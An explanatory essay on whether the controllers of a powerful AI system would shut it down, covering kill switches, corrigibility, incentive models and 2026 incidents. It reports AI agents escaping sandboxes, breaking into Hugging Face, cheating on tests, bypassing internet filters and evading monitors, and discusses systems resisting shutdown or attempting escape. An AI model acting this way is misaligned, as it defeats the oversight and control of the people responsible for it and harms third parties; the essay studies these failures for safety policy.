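# Would the controllers of a powerful AI system give it up or shut it down, and how does centralisation change their ability to do so?

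## What it takes to stop a powerful AI system

Shutting down an artificial intelligence (AI) system means ending every running copy of it. Companies routinely do this to their older AI products. The harder case is a system that is both dangerous and valuable. For example, it might be able to break into computer networks or do the work of skilled researchers, and it might earn its owner a great deal of money or give a government an edge over its rivals. The controller of such a system is the person, company or state that can decide whether it runs and what people use it for. Would the controller shut it down, and would it succeed if it tried?

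In September 2026 Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, asked Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, much the same questions. Vermeer considers a cut-off switch at a single site technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a worldwide one almost impossible. He also doubts that anyone would use a switch, even one that is easy to build, because the owner would lose business and fall behind competitors.

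### Weights, copies and agents

An AI system can run on many machines at once, so unplugging one may not stop it. The model itself is a file containing billions of numbers, called weights. Developers train it with a program that processes vast amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are good enough. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run a copy by loading the weights into the memory of specialised chips and using them to calculate an answer to each request. One file can supply thousands of copies at the same time. The biggest models need many chips per copy, so their owners run them in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of such chips with their power supply and cooling.

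An agent is a model joined to an ordinary program that runs the model's commands on some computer. The program returns the result of each command, the model writes the next one, and this loop can go on for hours or days. It is possible to stop either the model or the program while the other carries on.

*Control Room*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes a central service of the same name that tracks the jobs OpenAI's researchers run on its models and can stop them. Each job has an identifier. Before the software that runs a model answers a request, it checks with the service whether the job still has permission. If a person or a monitoring program has marked the job as stopped, the request fails. OpenAI says that model output ends at most 35 seconds after the instruction to stop. Output also stops if the service itself breaks down.

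CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's own program may keep running after that, though it gets nothing more from the model. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system. An order to Control Room ends one job, while other jobs that use the same weights continue. That is probably what a company wants when it needs to halt one misbehaving agent, but it does not shut down the model.

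### Blocking users, ending copies, deleting weights

"Shutting down" an AI system can mean several things, which differ greatly in what they leave running. The mildest is to block users. A company can close a customer's account or withdraw a model from sale, but its own staff may still run the model internally, where some of the riskiest work takes place. A pause in training can also be partial. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company continued smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards during that hold.

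Shutting down an AI system, in the strict sense, means ending every running copy inside and outside the company. The weights remain intact, so the owner can restart the system as soon as chips are free.

Deleting a system's weights can make a shutdown much harder to reverse. If no duplicate of the weights exists and all running copies are also stopped, restarting the system means training it again from the beginning, at great expense. Deletion alone does not stop copies that are already running, since these hold the weights in their chips' memory, and it does not remove duplicates on somebody else's disk. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) cites the safety policy that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had at that time, under which the company would halt training or even delete weights if it could not meet its own safety and security standards. A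 controller has much more to lose from deletion than from a stop it can soon reverse, so it might well agree to such a stop even if it would refuse to delete the weights.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term "kill switch" for anything from blocking a single network address to disconnecting a whole data centre. Less targeted measures interrupt more unrelated activity, which gives whoever must order them another reason to wait.

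### Ways of giving up control

Relinquishing a system means voluntarily giving up control of it. The controller can stop the system or hand it over to a buyer, a government or an international body. After a handover, the system keeps running and someone else decides what to do with it. Whether this reduces the danger depends on who the new controller is.

Or the controller can keep the system and let someone else hold the off switch. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described one version to Hall, in which every chip in a data centre would need a message from the authorities once a minute to keep operating. If communication failed, the system would shut down, whereas with an ordinary "stop" signal it would keep running. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips with a comparable "operating license" in 2024, according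 to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, though the center thinks present versions of the technology need hardening against sophisticated attacks.

If a company agrees to use chips that an outside party can switch off, it gives up control before a crisis rather than during one. The outside party then decides whether to stop the system, so the company does not have to be willing to stop it in the crisis. But the company still has to be willing to agree to the chips and to leave the switch in place.

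Legislative proposals differ on who decides whether to shut down an AI system. According to Hall, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in the summer of 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. That requirement alone leaves the decision with the developer. Feldgoise and colleagues note that some other proposals would let government officials order a shutdown.

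### Four conditions

A shutdown of a powerful system succeeds only if all of the following hold:

1. Someone with authority over the system decides to stop it.
2. The order reaches every running copy.
3. The system does not resist.
4. Nobody starts it again.

The first condition involves knowledge as well as will. Nitzberg worries that people may have to decide before they have all the information. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga made a similar complaint about a commercial product from the security firm CrowdStrike, saying that stopping an agent is easy but knowing in time which one to stop is hard. The product also bears on the fourth condition, since it blocks a stopped agent from launching again. But it works only inside the organisation that installs it, and can't stop a rival, a thief or a later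 management that has the weights from running the system again.

Meeting the second condition requires an inventory of what the person giving the order would need to know. Feldgoise and colleagues list where the trouble comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who has technical control of that measure, and how to contact them. Those people may not work for the company that developed the system. If a developer rents its computers, for example, their owner can also cut the power.

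An invented example shows how quickly moderate doubts add up. Suppose each condition holds with a probability of 0.9, given that the ones before it hold. Write $D$ for the decision, $O$ for the order reaching every copy, $N$ for no resistance and $S$ for the system staying off. Then

$$P(\text{shutdown}) = P(D)\cdot P(O \mid D)\cdot P(N \mid D,O)\cdot P(S \mid D,O,N) = 0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

If stopping a system takes four independent steps, each with a 0.9 probability of success, the attempt fails about one time in three. If the probability that the controller decides to stop the system is only 0.3, and the other three steps stay at 0.9, the overall chance of success drops to about 22%. Making the other three steps certain to succeed would raise it only to 30%, while doubling the probability of that decision would raise it to about 44%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why work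 on better switches could matter a lot or very little, depending on how likely the controller is to use one.

The words "given that the ones before it hold" matter because the conditions affect one another. If a controller hesitates for a month, copies have time to spread, and the order must then reach more places. A system that can persuade its controller that all is well defeats the first condition without disobeying an order. The all-or-nothing product is also too strict for systems such as a customer-service model, where one forgotten copy does little harm, but one surviving copy of a system that can duplicate itself may undo the whole effort.

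### Where the worry about resistance comes from

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and does not work to prevent them. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) say that such a system should also not deceive its programmers, should preferably help them turn it off, should repair or report a broken shutdown button, and should build only corrigible successors.

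In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He offered this as a small comfort, since he thought humanity would still feel greatly humbled. In another talk from around that year, he said he expected the machines to take control at some stage.

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo observed that people who quote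 this sentence often leave out the proviso. The proviso is odd because it makes human control depend on the machine's cooperation.

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a general argument for why cooperation might fail. He argued that sufficiently capable systems would tend to share certain drives whatever their final goals, including a drive to protect those goals from change. They would also tend to avoid being switched off, since a system that is off cannot achieve its goals. The argument assumes only that a system pursues some goal competently, not that it is conscious or fears death.

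Soares and colleagues built on this reasoning in a paper first released in 2014. They grant that programmers could simply stop the AI systems of the time. They argue that shutdown becomes a problem once a system is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, keeping people away from the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building other agents that have no button. They set out formal requirements for an agent without motives to do these things, and reported that no known design met them all.

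### One owner or many

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. Having a single machine under a single authority would also mean that an order to stop goes through the fewest steps, if that authority is willing to give it.

Hosting is centralised when one organisation keeps the weights and runs the model on computers that it owns or rents, even if those computers are in different buildings. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) proposed separate terms for two set-ups that policy papers tend not to distinguish. They call training distributed when a central organisation coordinates computers at several distant sites, and decentralised when a community supplies the computers and no central organisation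 coordinates them. They describe Grok 3 as trained at one site by xAI, GPT-4.5 as trained at many sites by OpenAI, and INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, as trained at many sites by many contributors.

Their definitions concern training, but the distinction also applies to running a finished model, which is what a shutdown has to stop. Axios is right that there is no single plug to pull when a powerful system runs across many computers. But a company with authority over all of them can send one order to every site, whereas fifty independent owners would all have to agree, and some may live under governments that do not want to help. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, raised this last problem in an interview, saying that AI systems can run on computing power outside American jurisdiction, as NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* reported in November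 2026.

Open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download, fall somewhere in between. The developer can no longer recall the file, but Kryś and colleagues argue that most people still cannot run the model at full scale, because running many copies takes specialised computers that are mostly in data centres and cost more than most people can pay. Intervention therefore remains possible at those data centres. A true peer-to-peer network, in which the participating computers coordinate directly with one another and replace any that drop out, could remove that option too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the "no off-switch problem", a term taken from Kryś and colleagues, who found in 2025 that no training network had yet become fully decentralised.

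Centralisation therefore makes it much easier to meet the second condition, an order that reaches every copy, and also the fourth if nobody else has the weights. It does this by leaving the first condition to a few people, who also have the most to lose from a shutdown.

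## Why the people in charge may not press the switch

If the switch works and a single controller can use it, whether the controller does so depends on what the system is worth, how bad and how likely a disaster would be, and how much of the gain and loss falls on the controller. A simple model with invented numbers shows how these factors combine.

### When stopping pays

Let $B$ be the value to everyone of keeping the system running, $D$ the cost of a disaster, and $p$ the chance of a disaster that a shutdown would prevent. Leaving the system on then costs $pD$ on average. Society as a whole gains from stopping when $pD$ exceeds $B$, that is, when

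$$p > \frac{B}{D}$$

The controller receives only a share $b$ of the value, since customers get some of it, and bears only a share $d$ of the loss, since most of the victims are other people. A controller who looks only at these shares stops when $p \cdot dD$ exceeds $bB$, or

$$p > \frac{b}{d}\cdot\frac{B}{D}$$

If a system is worth 10 billion dollars and a disaster would cost 1 trillion, society gains from stopping once the chance of disaster, $p$, is above 1%. If the company that runs the system keeps half of the value ($b = 0.5$) and bears 2% of the loss ($d = 0.02$), it would give up 5 billion dollars by stopping and lose 20 billion in a disaster, so it stops for its own sake only when $p$ is above 25%. When $p$ is between 1% and 25%, the company carries on although society would be better off if it stopped.

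Such a low $d$ is plausible. If a company worth 20 billion dollars does a trillion dollars of damage, it goes bankrupt and other people bear the rest. Even if a court held the company liable for the whole sum, the calculation would not change much.

A rival further raises the risk of disaster at which the company would shut its system down. If there is a 50% chance that another developer would cause the same disaster anyway, a shutdown prevents only half of the disasters that the system might cause. The company's threshold therefore doubles to 50%, while society's doubles to 2%.

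The length of the stop matters just as much. Suppose the 10 billion dollars is a year's value, and two weeks is enough to find and remove the fault. The value lost is then about 385 million dollars, and the company's threshold falls from 25% to just under 1%. This is probably part of why AI companies were willing to pause some of their work in 2026.

### Reluctance, outcry and delay

The model assumes a controller who knows $p$ and acts on it at once. In *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, published on Second Thoughts, the software engineer Steve Newman doubts that real decision-makers would do this well. He wrote the essay soon after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and took him back. He expects that nobody in control will want to shut the system down, that doing so will anger everyone around them, that they will put off the decision as long as possible, and that carrying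 it out will take much more than pushing a button.

The people in charge may be reluctant to shut down an AI system partly because a successful precaution leaves no proof that it was needed. If NASA had delayed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, there would have been no explosion to show that launching in cold weather was dangerous. Likewise, if someone stops an AI system in time, shareholders, employees and customers will know exactly what they have lost, while the benefit to everyone else is a somewhat lower chance of a disaster that did not happen.

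Each decision to wait can look sensible, because tomorrow's evidence may settle the matter, but the delays add up. In 2022 NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have set back the schedule. By the time the forecast clearly showed a hurricane, it was too late to move the rocket.

Newman illustrated the practical difficulty by imagining an engineer in 2023 who needed to stop OpenAI's GPT-4. The engineer would have had to shut down ChatGPT, several separate services for programmers and an unknown number of internal experiments. Microsoft also ran its own copies. A controller who misses some copies gives up nearly as much as one who stops them all, but may prevent much less harm, so a controller who expects to miss some has less reason to try.

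Newman would give the shutdown decision to an independent group, probably a government body, and compares it to the range safety officer who decides when to destroy a failed rocket. He would also write down the criteria beforehand and rehearse the procedure. In the model, a group with no share of the value has a threshold of zero and would stop the system at the slightest suspicion, so it would need the criteria to restrain it. Newman worries more that even an independent board will be pressured to keep the system running. If the system needed a licence that lapsed unless someone renewed it, delay would at least favour stopping.

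### If the developer catches an escape attempt

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that a developer might keep using an AI system even after catching it trying to escape, for example by copying its weights to outside computers. He had in mind systems that are extremely useful and that scheme against their developer fairly openly, because they are not very good at hiding it. The developer might keep using them out of irresponsibility or because competitors are close behind.

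Shlegeris said that he would not be shocked if each attempt had only about a 1% chance of success, even at a fairly careless company. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% only after 69 of them. The staff could therefore see dozens of attempts fail, and people get used to alarms that lead to nothing. The developer also can't count on training the behaviour away, because a few dozen examples may be too few to teach the system to stop, or may only teach it to be less obvious. Anyone who wants to continue can also say that the system was acting out a story from its training data.

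Other researchers expect that clear proof of a hostile system would bring a strong response from many governments. That seems plausible if the proof is clear and people outside the company learn of it. But the company sees it first, and the earliest cases may look ambiguous to outsiders, such as when a model tries something it could not have completed. A government is responsible for far more of the potential victims than the company is, so its threshold for acting should be lower, but it can act only if it hears about the incident.

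### The OpenAI board in November 2023

Neither argument has yet been tested on a system that could cause a catastrophe. Newman's test case is the dismissal of a person, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. OpenAI had given ultimate control to the board of a nonprofit, whose main power over the company was to replace the chief executive. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, executives at one meeting told the directors that the executive team would quit unless they explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. Nearly all employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Fortune (2023) described a pressure campaign by angry investors one day after the dismissal. Altman returned after four days, during which OpenAI had two replacement chief executives, according to Popular Science's *Actually, never mind, Sam Altman is back as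 OpenAI's CEO*.

Newman points out that senior employees were each about to receive millions of dollars from a share sale that valued the company at a reported 86 billion dollars, and that the sale would have fallen through without Altman. Employees also had the option of moving to Microsoft. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had not demanded Altman's return but had made plans to hire him and other staff if necessary, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The board could legally dismiss Altman, but it could not make employees stay and work for his successor.

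The case also fits the prediction of delay. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who joined the vote against Altman, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

A reader of Newman's essay replied that he had it backwards. The reader wrote that people first supported the board because they presumed Altman had done something bad, and turned against it only when no reason appeared. If the reader is right, a shutdown would hold as long as the people who ordered it could give a reason for it.

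Testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI complicates this. The former director Helen Toner described "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). Sutskever confirmed he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the jury he was honest. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that another former director, Tasha McCauley, said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told them. She also said the board heard reports of Altman and OpenAI's president calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

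So the directors did have reasons, but these were hard to explain in a short public statement, and they did not make them public while it mattered. The journalist Ezra Klein, whom Newman quotes, interviewed people on both sides and concluded that the dispute was a fight over control and had nothing to do with safety. No dangerous model was involved, so the case is weak evidence about what would happen if a board could show that a system was about to do great harm. It is better evidence about what happens when a board has a worrying pattern but no single piece of proof, which may well be the kind of evidence a board would have against an AI system.

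### OpenAI brings back GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, after 451 days as the default model, and replaced it with GPT-5. Users protested, many of them on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours and gave paying subscribers access again, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

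The protest went on for months, and Wu collected 61,846 original posts with that hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. It may have begun with relatively few people. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of these posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work and similar tasks. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, studied 150 posts from the first two days and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones and 38% of the English ones. Naito argues that once many users feel this way, a provider can no longer easily change or withdraw a model, even for safety reasons. All three samples consist of people who chose to post, so we can't tell from them how common the feeling was among ChatGPT's users.

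Wu records that OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because its answers flattered users too much, and that the company listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. These were safety concerns, but nobody suggested that restoring GPT-4o would risk a catastrophe. With $p$ close to zero, even a modest loss of subscribers justifies bringing a model back, so the threshold model predicts the reversal. The reversal doesn't show that OpenAI would have brought back a model it thought dangerous.

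Six months later, on 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered more of the warmth people had missed (OpenAI, 2026). Users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time the company went ahead. It had much less to lose once most people had moved to a substitute. Even then, it withdrew a product rather than shutting the model down. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the retired models would remain available to programmers through the company's API, the interface that lets other software use them.

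### A controller who would also die

The 25% threshold applies to a company when others bear most of the damage. It does not apply if the disaster is human extinction, because the people who run the company would die too. Someone who would refuse a 1% risk of death for any sum on offer should shut the system down once $p$ reaches 1%, even if they care about nobody else. For the very worst disasters, this brings the controller's incentives much closer to everyone else's. The incentive to shut down is much weaker if the controller would survive the disaster, such as a cyberattack that does a trillion dollars of damage. It is also weaker if the controller believes that a rival will kill everyone anyway.

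For extinction, then, the disagreement is about the size of $p$. Self-interest alone could lead a controller to carry on if they put $p$ at 0.1% and to stop if they put it at 10%. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but all three companies went on building more capable systems. Their leaders may think that the next system is very unlikely to cause extinction, or that the world is safer if they build it before somebody less careful does.

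There have been no such disasters, so nobody can estimate $p$ from past frequencies, and a person with billions at stake can arrive at a low estimate without being dishonest. Selection may also favour low estimates. If equally well-informed people disagree about the danger, those with high estimates are more likely to turn down or leave the job of running the system, which leaves the decision to people with lower estimates. A controller's fear of death therefore protects against disaster only to the extent that the controller recognises the danger.

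### Dependence raises the price of stopping

Keeping a system on can also become more valuable over time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and states because AI gradually replaces them in most roles, even without a sudden takeover. Companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they invest less in learning it, so fewer people can do it without AI. And as more of social and cultural life runs through AI systems, it becomes harder to stay out of them.

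Their subject is the loss of human influence, but the same mechanisms make a shutdown more expensive. If $B$ in the earlier example grows tenfold to 100 billion dollars and nothing else changes, society's threshold rises from 1% to 10%. The company's rises from 25% to 250%, so no probability of disaster would lead it to stop for its own sake. The rise in society's threshold gives even an unselfish controller a reason to hesitate. If hospitals can no longer work without the system, turning it off may kill people. Newman compares shutting down an AI deeply integrated into the economy to shutting off the internet.

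How much would be lost in a shutdown depends on how useful AI becomes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, companies will keep more of their staff and lose less by stopping. GPT-4o's retirement also suggests that dependence on a particular model can fade within months when a good successor exists. But a successor helps only if it lacks the fault that made the shutdown necessary. If every leading model shares the fault, perhaps because developers all train them in much the same way, there is nothing to switch to, and stopping means losing the value of all of them together. Newman therefore advises against using advanced AI for critical systems and against letting much of the economy depend on a single design. Both precautions mean giving up some of the system's value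 long before anyone knows whether a shutdown will be necessary.

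## What AI companies did in 2026 when their systems misbehaved

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each stopped or held back some of their AI work because of safety concerns. None of the systems had caused a catastrophe, but some had broken into other organisations' computers, and several were among their owners' most capable models. These decisions are probably the best evidence so far about whether controllers will shut down a powerful AI system.

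### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the models off the internet. The models found ways out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that no person directed the activity and attributes most of it to a research model that the company never planned to release.

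OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know who controlled the agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to some of the company's agents, which gained administrator access to one of its research clusters that day. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report. During the week before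 this discovery, nobody at OpenAI could have stopped the agents in response to the attack, however willing they were.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the attack and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on a shared software service, and noticed agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same kind of test that later produced the attack, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service, the security team took it offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

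Stopping the test on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, would probably have caused OpenAI little more than a delay, so the value of the system doesn't explain why the test continued. The people who saw the early signs seem not to have recognised how serious they were. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of the response in early July did not know about the message board or its significance. Stopping in June might not have prevented the attack, since the agents found a new way out within days of the rebuild. Stopping in May might have helped more, because OpenAI was still training its research models then and thinks the training may have reinforced some of the cheating that later led to the break-in.

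### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

On 20 July OpenAI stopped the running tests and blocked new ones. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every job that used the research model or closely related models. On 29 July they found one more version of the model still running, with little traffic, and shut that down too. OpenAI took nine days to find every running version on its own systems, with one owner in charge and no sign that anyone objected.

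OpenAI's shutdown of its research model was the most complete of the year. OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to researchers. But the company kept the weights, and no customer was using the model. The shutdown did not extend to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the break-in. OpenAI's argument for treating the two differently was that the tests had run without the protections that customers' versions have. When the company later added ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, attempts to compromise the infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

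On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models that it did intend to sell. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the pause. One was the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents had also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The other was a precaution, because there was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability classed as "Critical" in OpenAI's safety rules.

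OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Customers could still use its products throughout. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused great cost and delay. The new monitoring will continue after any pause, and it takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was also rewriting the safety rules it had to meet.

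### The 30-minute rule

The procedure that OpenAI described in August would require responders to have a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it.

The procedure starts with detectors that check the model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text. If they find something suspicious, more powerful AI systems examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a problem. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

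In July this monitoring did not cover the tests that led to the break-in. It now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and all tool use by Astra models. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It is working on a way to end evaluations if nobody responds to the alert, and it wants severe cases to eventually trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

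OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its detection of this sort of behaviour while investigating the incident. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The system missed 20 of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight in all ten. The 30 minutes start only when the monitor catches an attack.

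### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions. Its task was to find information about a person from a few biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. After its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filters and sent questions through it to a public chatbot. In July, OpenAI had described similar persistence in another model and noted that earlier models stopped when they hit such a limit.

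OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically. It did not, and staff were confused about whether they should stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That is about five times as long as responders are allowed for the most severe alerts, though OpenAI may not have classed this alert as one of them. OpenAI's later cut-off service, Control Room, would help when an automatic stop fails, but it would not resolve confusion among staff about whether to use it.

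OpenAI said that it would never resume training that model, even though the scoring system had already penalised the behaviour. On 25 September it announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, but ChatGPT and the service for programmers kept running. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the decision to different incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

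Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not said how long its pause in training an advanced model would last. It quoted Sydney von Arx, who founded the AI safety organisation Nightingale and wondered whether OpenAI would patch the problem and restart as fast as possible, or find the root cause.

The pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts with the incident on 20 September. Training restarted only six days after the broader pause was announced.

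During the pause, OpenAI had its own AI agents attack its training systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of the many internal services that still had some connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and now trains its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages, without live internet access. OpenAI therefore did more than close the gap that the September agent had used, so von Arx's fear of a quick patch looks only partly justified. OpenAI has not explained what improvements would justify restoring access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

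Outsiders had little say in the restart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research said on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

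During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI enforces this stricter rule, a run will stop by default unless somebody makes the case for continuing. But OpenAI would write the case itself and decide whether it was good enough. OpenAI calls full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration.

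### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model to the public in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits people had set for it, and the company shelved the release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the model as an example of holding back a release to allow more time to meet the company's safety standards.

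By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up the sales it could have made from a new product, and it did so before any customer came to harm. Both facts make the decision better evidence of willingness to give up a system than the July shutdown of a research prototype. But holding back a new product is easier than withdrawing an old one. Nobody outside the company depended on GPT-6.1 Astra, so there were no users to protest as they had over GPT-4o. Shelving the release also doesn't rule out internal use.

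### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had got out of test environments and reached real outside systems. An outside partner had been running the tests, and the network isolation had been set up wrongly. Qianlong reports that two of the affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. Like OpenAI, Anthropic could not decide to stop the activity while it was happening because it did not know about it.

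Anthropic then halted cybersecurity evaluations run by outside partners and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training. By mid-October it had started to limit its newest models' access to the live internet, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

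Six months before these pauses, Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause. A new version of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to halt training when the company could not meet its own standards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The threshold model predicts this behaviour from a company with close rivals.

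A company can evidently pause some work without a binding promise to do so. But the summer pause covered only part of Anthropic's training and lasted a few weeks, while the old pledge was to stop developing more capable models for as long as the safeguards were missing, which could have meant many months. The pause is therefore weak evidence of whether the company would accept a halt on that scale.

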